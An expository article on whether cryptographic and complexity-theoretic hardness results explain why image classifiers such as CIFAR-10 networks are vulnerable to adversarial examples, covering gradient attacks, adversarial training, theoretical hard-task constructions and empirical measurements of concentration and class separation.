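# Do cryptographic hardness results explain why real neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples?

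## What are adversarial examples, and what could explain them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Adversarial examples first troubled spam filters and malware detectors, according to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019). Around 2013, researchers found the same weakness in neural networks that classify images, which was surprising because the changes were often too small for a person to notice. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using examples with known answers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*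 (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes the origins of the phenomenon as mysterious.

One proposed explanation comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. A classifier that resists such changes may exist, but finding it or running it may take more computing than is feasible. Other researchers attribute the vulnerability to a shortage of training examples or to current training methods. Distinguishing between these explanations requires exact definitions of what an attacker may do and what resources are needed to resist the attack.

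### One picture and its budget

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker starts with a picture of a horse that a network labels correctly and may raise or lower each of these numbers slightly.

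The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. The change consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the image, so measuring it requires a norm, a rule that gives the whole change a single size. The usual choice for images is the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any single value. The standard budget on CIFAR-10 under this norm is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may move each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The attack succeeds if the altered image stays within the budget and the network's top answer is anything other than the correct label. In the standard test, the attacker also knows everything about the network, including its parameters.

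A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. The two can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues examined a normally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Nobody can measure robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Even if the attacker keeps to whole levels, each of the 3,072 numbers in the horse picture can take up to 17 values, which allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's public ranking of robust networks, notes that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In practice, researchers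 run strong attacks and report as "robust accuracy" the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried. This figure is an upper bound on the true one, because the attacks may have missed an adversarial example for some of those pictures.

### How attacks and adversarial training work

The basic attack is projected gradient descent. It uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answer fits the correct label, and the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each of the 3,072 input numbers, the direction in which a small change would make the loss rise. One step goes like this:

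x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

The attack computes the gradient ∇L at the current picture x, keeps only its sign for each number, and moves every number by the same small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used seven steps of two levels each on CIFAR-10, with ε set to eight levels. Without the projection, seven steps in the same direction would move a number by fourteen levels.

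The same paper gave the standard statement of the defence, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for a picture, y for its label, δ for the attacker's change, and E for the average over pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep the average loss low even under those changes. Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training pictures, the program computes attacks against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping their original labels. It computes a new attack each time a picture comes up again, because the network has changed since the last one.

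Neither problem is guaranteed to be solved, since the loss has many local peaks and an attack can get stuck on a low one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they concluded that gradient-based attacks solve the inner problem well enough in practice. Their network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack, while ordinary training gives 95.2% clean accuracy and next to no robustness. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the now common ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training against one-step attacks takes less computation,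 but Mądry and colleagues found that at this budget the network learned to handle only that attack and had no resistance to stronger ones. Later one-step recipes do better, but in the comparison in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the only method to beat the best fast one on CIFAR-10 was a multi-step method that took several times as much computation.

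Because a weak attack flatters the defence, the field has settled on a common test, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks, and counts a picture as lost if any one of them succeeds:

1. projected gradient descent with step sizes that adjust themselves;
2. the same procedure with a different loss, which still gives a usable gradient when the network's answers are extremely confident;
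3. an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label;
4. a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack combines different attacks because some defences only make gradients useless, without removing the adversarial examples. One network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second. AutoAttack lowered the claimed robust accuracy of 13 of 49 published defences by more than ten points. Adversarial training held up much better. For example, the network published by Mądry's group scored 44.04%, three points below its claimed figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the test that researchers widely regard as the most reliable.

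### Three kinds of cost

Suppose a robust classifier for photographs exists. Obtaining and using it has three separate requirements: enough training examples, enough computing time to train it, and enough computing time to run it on a new picture.

An encrypted message shows how these differ. Someone who intercepts a long enough message usually has all the information needed to read it, because only one key turns it into sensible text. With unlimited time, the eavesdropper could try every key, but for a modern cipher this would take far too long. Anyone who already has the key can read the message at once. Theorists would call reading the message without the key information-theoretically possible, because the data determine the answer, but computationally infeasible. In learning, the sample complexity is the number of examples that would suffice given unlimited computing time. A low sample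 complexity does not guarantee short training, and a classifier that took a long time to find can still run in milliseconds.

In this literature, an algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, meaning some fixed power of the size of the problem. For an input of n = 3,072 numbers, n² is about 9.4 million steps, which is trivial, while 2ⁿ is a number with 925 digits. The definition is crude, and Degwekar and colleagues warn that polynomial time is only a proxy for feasibility. A running time of n⁵⁰ counts as efficient but would be infeasible in practice. The definition also describes how running time grows over a family of ever larger tasks, whereas CIFAR-10 has one size, so a theorem about efficiency does not translate directly into hours on an actual machine.

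### Five cases

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable. Either no robust classifier exists, or finding one takes too much training data, or finding one is computationally intractable even with enough data, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, by the same three researchers and Yin Tat Lee, added a fifth possibility, that a robust classifier might exist, and might even be easy to write down, but take infeasibly long to classify a single input. Degwekar and colleagues placed this case second and numbered the list from 1 to 5. The cases can then be told apart by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

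| Case | Does a robust classifier exist? | Can one run efficiently? | Is a feasible amount of data enough? | Can training find one efficiently? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | | | | vulnerability is unavoidable |
| 2 | yes | no | | | hardness |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | | data |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | hardness |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | method |

The hardness explanation therefore covers two different situations. In case 2, a good classifier would take too long to run, so no training method could help. In case 4, a good classifier would run quickly, but finding it would take too much computation. Theorists have built artificial tasks of both kinds. Case 3 is the data explanation, and its remedy is more or better examples. Case 5 is the method explanation, in which some feasible network design and training method would produce robust networks from the data people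 already have. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) attributes part of the vulnerability to the final layer of the usual network design.

Some theorems support case 1. They rest on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a classifier divides a high-dimensional sphere or cube into a few classes of reasonable size, most points lie close to a border, whatever the shape of the classes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) lists several earlier results of this kind. Photographs, however, are nothing like points spread evenly over a cube. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also pointed out that people are already robust classifiers, since they recognise the horse before and after the attack and make few mistakes. This seems a strong reply, and it also counts against case 2, since people recognise a horse at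 a glance. How far the reply holds depends on how robust people are at a given budget, which is an empirical question.

The five cases are compatible with the many descriptions of what goes wrong inside a trained network. For example, Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the set of pictures that an ordinary network confidently assigns to one CIFAR-10 class, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which those pictures vary. They found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, against 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every picture, including pictures of other classes, which would explain why the attack is easy. But it doesn't explain why training produces such sets. There may be too few examples, the training method may be poor, or a better solution may exist that no feasible search can find.

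Which case holds can depend on the task, the attacker's budget and the standard of success, so the cases exclude one another only when all three are fixed. With a budget of zero, the standard is ordinary accuracy, and existing methods already exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. With a budget of half the colour range, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues observed, so no classifier can be right about more than one class and case 1 holds. The case must change at some budget between these two, and it may change more than once.

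The definitions also allow the errors at a single budget to have more than one cause. The benchmark marks a network wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label, on the assumption that no change of 8/255 alters what a picture shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network, which had a robust accuracy of 74%, and showed people the resulting pictures in a small study. One was a CIFAR-10 horse that people no longer called a horse. The researchers estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels, and that human accuracy on such data levels off near 90%. For that tenth, case 1 holds in effect, since a classifier that agreed with human judgement would still be marked wrong. More data might recover some of the remaining 16 or so points between the network's 74% and the human 90%, and a better method might recover others, while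 the rest could be impossible to recover with any feasible computation.

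## How can a task be easy to learn but infeasible to learn robustly?

To prove that some robust accuracy is beyond any feasible computation, we need at least one task where ordinary training succeeds and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can find one from examples. Theorists have built several such tasks since 2018. In each, a designer fixes a hidden rule, uses it to generate labelled examples, and gives the learner only the examples. The two classes, 0 and 1, are always equally common, so a random guess is right half the time.

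### Hiding two classes in Gaussian noise

The oldest construction, which Bubeck and colleagues published in May 2018, relies on distributions that share many moments. The moments of a distribution are the averages of t, t², t³ and so on, where t is a number drawn from it. The standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, has 0, 1 and 0 as its first three moments. A coin toss with outcomes −1 and +1 has the same three, and so does a distribution that produces 0 two-thirds of the time and −√3 and +√3 one-sixth of the time each. The closest values of the coin toss and the three-valued distribution, 1 and √3, are 0.73 apart, so you can tell from a single draw which of the two it came from. But someone who knows only the first three moments cannot tell them from each other or from the bell curve.

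With more values, the distributions can agree on more moments. Bubeck and colleagues place one distribution on the m zeros of a Hermite polynomial and the other on the m + 1 zeros of the next Hermite polynomial. Both then match the Gaussian on at least the first m moments, while the gap between their values shrinks only like 1/√m. Adding a little Gaussian noise turns the isolated values into narrow, smooth peaks.

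The designer then hides this pair of distributions in d-dimensional space, using k secret perpendicular directions chosen at random, with k much smaller than d. Along each secret direction, class 0 points follow one distribution and class 1 points follow the other. In every remaining direction, both classes are Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify a point by measuring it along each one and checking which set of peaks the measurements fall near. The classes differ by about 1/√m along most of the k directions, so by Pythagoras the distance between them is about √(k/m). This classifier withstands any change to a point up to a fixed fraction of that distance.

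A learner that doesn't know the secret directions has little to guide its search for them. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the secret ones, so the data look Gaussian along it. Because the moments match, the data still look almost exactly Gaussian along a direction slightly closer to a secret one.

At this point the task is infeasible even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that reveals the label, with value 0 for class 0 and a small value ρ for class 1. Logistic regression or any other simple method quickly learns to use this coordinate and classifies perfectly. But an attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can overwrite the coordinate, so the learner then has to rely on the hidden directions.

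### What hardness for statistical queries means

Bubeck and colleagues proved their result in the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced for learners that receive only averages, never individual examples. The learner submits a function that gives every possible example a score between 0 and 1, and it receives the average score of each class with an error of up to τ, the precision. For instance, it might request the share of class 0 points whose third coordinate is above 1.2. Most standard methods fit this model, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, because a gradient step uses the average of a quantity computed for each example.

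The hardness proof is essentially a counting argument. The designer draws the secret subspace, which the k directions span, from an exponentially large family of subspaces that are almost perpendicular to one another. Any one query can distinguish the data from pure Gaussian noise for only a tiny share of these subspaces. For the rest, the answer for pure Gaussian noise is within the permitted error. Each query therefore rules out few candidates, so the learner needs a huge number of queries.

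In full, the theorem holds for any sufficiently small positive numbers ρ and γ, and c and c′ below are fixed positive constants:

- Almost all data points lie within a distance of order √d from the origin.
- There is a classifier that withstands Euclidean changes of order √(1/γ) and is wrong on a vanishing share of points. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find one with at most 1% robust error.
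- A linear classifier that is correct on unaltered points can be learned in polynomial time.
- For any budget above ρ, an SQ learner that reaches 1% robust error needs at least 2 to the power dᶜ queries, even if the answers are accurate to within 2 to the power −d^(c′γ).

Estimating an average to within τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples, so a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, and an exponentially fine precision takes more than anyone could collect. The bound therefore holds even for learners with much more accurate averages than any real training set provides.

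The budget, however, is small relative to the data. More secret directions push the classes further apart, but they also show up more strongly in the averages, and the proof works only while k log m stays below a fixed fraction of m log d. If m is around d^γ, this limits the distance √(k/m) to about √(1/γ). Letting γ shrink as d grows raises the limit slightly, and the version that Bubeck and colleagues published in 2019 reaches a distance of (log d)^0.49. Between d = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, that distance grows from about 2.6 to 3.6, while the typical length of a data point, √d, grows from 32 to 1,000. So the changes that the robust classifier withstands shrink relative to the size of the data as d grows.

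An SQ bound needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only SQ learners. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new point the label of the most similar stored example, is outside the model because it uses individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expected it to fail on their task because distances to the points of either class have nearly the same distribution, but they could not prove that algorithms in general would fail. Some SQ-hard problems are also known to be easy for other algorithms. Suppose a label records whether the number of ones in certain secret positions of a bit string is even or odd. Averages give almost no information about the positions, but an algorithm with enough individual examples can find them by solving linear equations. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues knew of no exponentially SQ-hard problems that an efficient algorithm could solve, except linear ones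 like this. They thought a similar shortcut was very unlikely for their own task because it uses real numbers instead of bits.

### Pseudorandom strings and the key that recognises them

Theorists have to rely on a cryptographic assumption to rule out every efficient algorithm. Later in 2018, Bubeck and colleagues built a task on a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. Class 0 consists of random n-bit strings and class 1 of generator outputs from n/2-bit seeds, so telling the classes apart is infeasible by definition.

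A robust classifier nevertheless exists, because generator outputs are so rare. With n = 100 there are 2⁵⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰ strings, and fewer than one random string in 5,000 is within eight bit flips of any output. Suppose a classifier answers "class 1" whenever some output is within four flips of its input. An attacker who may flip four bits cannot fool it on any class 1 string, and can fool it on fewer than one in 5,000 random ones. The same argument works for longer strings when the attacker may flip a fixed fraction of the bits. Flipping r bits moves a string by a Euclidean distance of √r, so the tolerated distance grows like √n, as do the distances between data points. Bubeck and colleagues call such a classifier maximally robust. But it has to compare its input with every output, which takes exponential time, and no fast classifier beats guessing. The task therefore belongs to case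 2 of the five cases.

Case 4 needs a robust classifier that is fast to run and infeasible to find, and for this Bubeck and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. Their choice was the Blum–Blum–Shub generator of 1986. The designer picks two large primes p and q, each with remainder 3 when divided by 4, and multiplies them to get N. Starting from a secret number, the generator squares repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. For each result it outputs one bit, which records whether the number is even or odd, and at the end it outputs the last number in full. (Bubeck and colleagues run the same sequence backwards, so that the full number comes first and serves as the seed.)

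To see how the key works, take the tiny primes p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77, and start from 9. Squaring 9 gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. Squaring again gives 16, then 256, which leaves 25. The output is a 0 for each of the even numbers 4 and 16, followed by 25. Someone who knows the primes can undo the squaring. The number 25 has four square roots modulo 77 (5, 16, 61 and 72), and only 16 is itself a square, so the number before 25 was 16. It is even, matching the second 0 in the output. The square root of 16 that is itself a square is 4, also even, so the string passes the test. A random string almost never passes, because its last number is a square only about one time in four, and each earlier bit then matches with probability one half.

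For large N, no known efficient method finds these roots without the factors of N. The formal argument relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish squares modulo N from certain non-squares without knowing the factors. Under this assumption, no efficient learner does better than chance on the task, though a learner with unlimited time could succeed with a number of examples proportional to the length of the key. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the ordinary task easy.

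### The dispute over the fast classifier

Bubeck and colleagues stated that every task in this family has a maximally robust classifier that is also efficiently computable. But their argument relied on two different classifiers, a very robust but slow one from the counting argument and a fast one from the key. They did not show that a single classifier can be both very robust and fast.

Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that the key works only on intact outputs. In the toy example, the last number, 25, is 0011001 in binary. If the attacker flips the final bit, it becomes 24, which is not a square modulo 77, and the test wrongly classifies the string as random. The keyholder can try undoing every possible combination of flips and test each result. For a fixed number c of flips in an n-bit string, this means on the order of nᶜ candidates, which counts as efficient because c does not grow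 with n. For a string of 1,000 bits, five flips already give about 8 trillion candidates, and 100 flips give about 10¹⁴⁰. So the fast classifier provably corrects only a constant number of changed bits, however long the string.

In 2019 nobody knew whether the factors of N could help against more flips. Degwekar and colleagues linked this question to a long-standing open problem in number theory, whether the factors help at all to recognise the generator's output without the full number at the end, which an attacker could delete.

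In the published version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that it was "not clear" that an efficient robust classifier exists for the original task, since an attacker can corrupt the seed. They adopted a repair that Degwekar and colleagues had proposed, in which the designer passes every string through an error-correcting code. The code adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover the original string after some of the bits have changed. The keyholder decodes the string and then applies the test. The decoder is public, but a learner without the key gets only the original string, which still looks random, so the counterexample still holds.

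### An example small enough to work by hand

Degwekar and colleagues used the same code in a simpler construction, which replaces the generator with a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the function's secret key can compute it quickly, but its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone else, even after they have seen the outputs for many other inputs. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and their existence is the minimal assumption of cryptography.

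A version with 3-bit inputs fits on a page. The secret is a table that gives one output bit for each of the eight inputs:

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To make an example, the designer draws an input x at random and attaches a check bit. The check bit equals F(x) in class 0 and the opposite in class 1. He then writes each of the four bits five times, which is the simplest error-correcting code, and puts a label bit in front. The result has 21 bits. For x = 101, where F(x) = 0, the examples look like this:

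| | Label bit | x, repeated | Check bit, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 | 11111 00000 11111 | 00000 |
| Class 1 | 1 | 11111 00000 11111 | 11111 |
| Class 1 after an attack with two flips | 0 | 11111 00000 11111 | 10111 |

The easy classifier reads the label bit and is always right on unaltered examples. The attacker always sets that bit to 0, so the classifier always answers "class 0" and its accuracy falls to 50%. In the last row of the table, the attacker also uses a second flip to change the check bit.

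The keyholder ignores the label bit and takes a majority vote within each block of five. The damaged block 10111 still gives 1, so the blocks decode to x = 101 and a check bit of 1. The table gives F(101) = 0, which differs from the check bit, so the keyholder correctly answers class 1. Any two flips leave at least three correct bits in every block, so this classifier withstands any attack that flips at most two bits. No classifier can be robust to three flips, because the class 0 and class 1 examples for x = 101 differ in six positions, and three flips to each can turn them into the same string.

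The toy version is not hard to learn robustly, though. Each training example reveals one entry of the secret table, because the label bit shows whether the check bit is F(x) or its opposite. A learner needs about 22 examples on average to see all eight inputs. It then has the whole table and can classify as robustly as the designer.

This strategy fails once the input is long. With 128 bits, the table would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries. After a trillion training examples, the chance of having seen a new input before would be below one in 10²⁶, and the known entries would not help predict the others. The designer cannot write out such a table either, so he uses a pseudorandom function with, say, a 128-bit key. Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a learner with unlimited time could identify the right one from somewhat more than 128 examples. But a machine that tested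 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

The fivefold repetition also has to be replaced. With 128 input bits and a check bit, the whole string would have 646 bits, but flipping three in the check bit's block would still mislead the keyholder. Degwekar and colleagues therefore use a code that spreads every bit of the message across the whole string, which lets their keyholder withstand changes to any eighth of the bits. Better codes raise this to almost a quarter, and a variant sketched in the paper would reach almost half. But no efficiently learned classifier does noticeably better than chance against the attacker who overwrites the label bit.

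Their definition of hardness also sets two conditions on the attack. It must be efficient, because altered inputs that are infeasible to find would be no threat in practice, and the same attack must work against every efficient learner. Overwriting the label bit meets both conditions. Attacks on real networks typically meet only the first, since projected gradient descent computes a new change for each network.

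### A function without a short key

The 128-bit task is an example of case 4 because the keyholder's classifier is fast. Degwekar and colleagues obtain case 2 by replacing the pseudorandom function with one that is hard on average, meaning that no efficient program computes it noticeably better than by guessing. A function chosen at random will do, because there are far more functions on n bits than short programs. The code and the label bit stay the same, and there is no longer a key to find. The label bit still makes ordinary classification trivial, and a classifier with unlimited time is still robust to changes in an eighth of the bits. But once the attacker has overwritten the label bit, no efficient classifier beats chance, however it was trained.

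This result requires no cryptographic assumption, which makes it stronger than the others in one respect. But the designer can't produce the data efficiently, since he too would have to compute the hard function. A cryptographic assumption lets him avoid this problem. He draws a random string z, applies a one-way permutation f (a one-way function that reshuffles the strings of a given length) and publishes f(z) with a single bit computed from z. He knows z, so he can compute the bit easily, while a classifier that sees only f(z) would have to invert f to check it.

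### When the noise itself makes the task hard

In all the tasks so far, nobody could learn to classify even unaltered examples without the label-revealing coordinate, and the attacker's only role is to remove that coordinate. One could object that these tasks are about ordinary hard learning and have little to do with perturbations. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this about their pseudorandom-function task. Their last construction avoids the problem because it has no label-revealing coordinate and the learner can work out exactly how both classes are generated.

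The construction uses parity checks. A parity check names some positions in a bit string and requires an even number of ones there. Class 0 contains every 8n-bit string that satisfies a list of 2n checks, and class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. Given enough unaltered examples, a learner can recover a complete list of checks by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. It can then classify every unaltered string and generate new examples of either class, which a learner without the key can't do in the pseudorandom-function task.

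The attack flips a few positions at random, without looking for weaknesses in a particular classifier. A typical check covers about half of all positions, so even a few flips make its result close to a coin toss. The formal basis is learning parity with noise, the problem of solving a system of linear equations over bits when a small share of the equations are wrong. Gaussian elimination fails because it combines equations and the errors accumulate. The best general algorithms that Degwekar and colleagues cite take time close to exponential in n. If this problem is infeasible, a noisy class 0 string looks random to any efficient learner. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so noisy class 1 strings look random too, and no efficient learner can separate the classes.

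The designer's trapdoor is a set of n special checks that follow from the public list but cover very few positions each. The designer builds the list around these checks, and finding them in it is as hard as the noise problem. Each special check covers an odd number of positions. A string in class 0 has an even number of ones in those positions. Strings in class 1 are class 0 strings with every bit flipped, so they have an odd number of ones there and fail every special check. To classify a string, the keyholder counts how many special checks it fails.

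To see why the count is robust, take n = 10,000, which gives strings of 80,000 bits. Each special check covers 31 positions, and each position occurs in at most 31 special checks, apart from a negligible chance of bad luck in the design. An attacker who flips 100 bits can therefore change the result of at most 3,100 of the 10,000 checks. At most 3,100 fail for a class 0 string and at least 6,900 for a class 1 string, so a majority vote is always right. In general the keyholder withstands about √n flips. (The numbers only illustrate the counting, not the hardness.)

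In a related version of the task, the attacker may flip about a tenth of the bits, far more than 100 in 80,000. A classifier with unlimited time can still identify the class, because the two sets of strings are far apart. But Degwekar and colleagues assume that no short trapdoor exists at this noise level, even one found through unlimited advance study of the code. Under that assumption, no efficient robust classifier exists, so raising the limit on flips moves the task into case 2.

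They also give a version that uses whole numbers modulo q instead of bits and relies on the related problem of learning with errors. The attacker may shift every coordinate slightly, as in maximum-norm attacks on images. The keyholder's classifier withstands shifts of up to q/(4m) per coordinate, where m is the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates, that is about 1/12,000 of the range, compared with about 1/32 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

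The bit version is easy to learn by Gaussian elimination, a method the SQ model excludes. A learner that receives only averages would probably fail even on the unaltered strings, because an unknown parity check has almost no effect on those averages. The task therefore separates ordinary from robust learning for algorithms in general, but probably not for gradient descent on a neural network. In the hidden-subspace task, by contrast, gradient descent learns the easy part quickly, but the hardness proof covers only SQ learners.

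### The shared recipe

The five main constructions all combine two signals. The first is easy to learn, but an attacker can easily destroy it. The second survives the attack but is infeasible to extract without the secret.

| Task | Easy, brittle signal | Robust signal | Secret | Why learning it is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | added coordinate | values along k directions | the directions | proven, for SQ learners only |
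| Trapdoor generator inside a code | added coordinate | whether the string came from the generator | the factors of N | quadratic residuosity assumption |
| Pseudorandom function inside a code | added bit | whether the check bit matches | the key | one-way functions exist |
| Average-case hard function inside a code | added bit | whether the check bit matches | none that is short enough to use | proven, for all efficient classifiers |
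| Parity checks with noise | exact parity checks | majority vote of special checks | the special checks | learning parity with noise is hard |

The tasks in these proofs are designed so that a learner without the secret gains essentially no advantage from the robust signal, even with a very large training set. They cannot contain even a weak pattern that an efficient learner could find and that the attacker could not reverse within the budget. If such a pattern agreed with the label 60% of the time, a learner could reach 60% robust accuracy from it alone, and the proof that the learner cannot beat guessing would fail.

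## Do natural images meet the conditions of the hard tasks?

The hard tasks can explain the vulnerability of real networks only if real data share the properties that make those tasks hard. A robust classifier has to exist, a brittle signal has to make ordinary training succeed, and the robust signal has to be infeasible to extract from examples. Researchers have tested the first two conditions directly on photographs. The evidence on the third is the accuracy that trained networks reach under attack.

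### Does concentration of measure rule out a robust classifier?

Computational hardness can explain why photograph classifiers are vulnerable only if a robust classifier for photographs exists. Theorems on concentration of measure suggest that none does, but most of them concern spheres, cubes and similar shapes. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) comes closer to photographs by assuming that the pictures come from a generator, a program, usually a neural network, that turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers, the latent code, into a picture.

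Any classifier of the pictures also divides the space of codes into one region for each class. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if there are two equally common classes, at least 95% of codes lie within two units of the border, whatever its shape. A flat border has the fewest codes this close to it. A typical code has length about √d, so two units is 20% of its length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

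The result carries over to images if the generator is smooth. Suppose that moving the code by one unit changes the image by at most L. Then, for any classifier, including a person, the generator can turn at least 95% of images into another image within distance 2L that the classifier puts in the other class. This change is small compared with the image if L is small compared with √d and images have about the same norm as their codes.

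Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. They found that for a quarter of the pictures, some change of at most 10% of the picture's length must alter the classifier's answer. The standard budget of eight levels per value amounts to about 6% of the length of a mid-grey picture. The bound therefore allows a classifier to withstand the standard budget on at least three quarters of the pictures.

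Actual networks were far less robust than this limit allows. Changing a picture by 0.02% of its length was enough to alter an ordinary network's answer on a quarter of the pictures. Adversarial training raised this to 0.2%, still only one-fiftieth of the bound. Fawzi and colleagues thought the bound itself was probably too high, because they had to estimate the smoothness cautiously.

They also argued that if people really are hard to fool, no smooth generator with a very large d can describe natural images, because such a generator would imply that small changes can fool people too. Bubeck and colleagues similarly concluded that L may have to be very large for real photographs, in which case the theorem holds but sets no useful limit.

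### Measuring concentration in the data

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, dropped the generator and worked from the pictures themselves. Any imperfect classifier has an error region, the set of inputs that it gets wrong. An attacker with budget ε can succeed on every picture within ε of that region. The least damage that an attacker can do to a classifier with error rate α is therefore

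h(α, ε) = the smallest share of pictures within ε of E, over all regions E that contain at least a share α of the pictures.

If photographs were highly concentrated, most of them would be near even a small error region. To test this, Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for error regions with few pictures nearby. They took the CIFAR-10 pictures in the densest parts of the data, grouped them into 40 clusters, enclosed each cluster in a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that with more boxes and enough pictures, the share of pictures near the best region of this shape approaches the true minimum.

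With a budget of 8/255, they found a region that contained 5.94% of the test pictures and had 18.13% within reach. To compare with the network of Mądry's group, they also looked for a region with about the same clean error as that network:

| Data and budget | Clean error of the network | Its error under attack | Clean error of the region | Share of pictures within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
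| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

On handwritten digits, the network was already close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most 29 of the 53 points of error, and possibly fewer, because a search over boxes can miss better regions. The gap has since narrowed. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a clean error of 6.32% and an error under attack of 26.29%, about eight points above the error Mahloujifar and colleagues found attainable at a similar clean error.

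This evidence removes one obstacle to a robust classifier but does not provide one. The calculation assumes that the classifier is correct everywhere outside the error region, and Mahloujifar and colleagues noted that finding such a classifier might be much harder or even infeasible. The cryptographic tasks would pass the same test, since each has a robust classifier that no efficient learner can find.

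### How far apart are the classes?

A more direct way to show that a robust classifier exists is to measure the distance between pictures of different classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by about 0.21 in the maximum norm, or about 54 of the 256 pixel levels. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to eight levels can bring two pictures at most 16 levels closer together. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest training picture would therefore classify every training picture correctly under every allowed attack.

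This is weaker evidence than it seems. The maximum norm measures only the largest difference across the 3,072 values, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them, even if both show horses. The nearest training picture to a new photograph often belongs to the wrong class, so the rule that is perfect on the training pictures does badly on new ones. The measurement does show that the benchmark's labels don't contradict one another within the budget.

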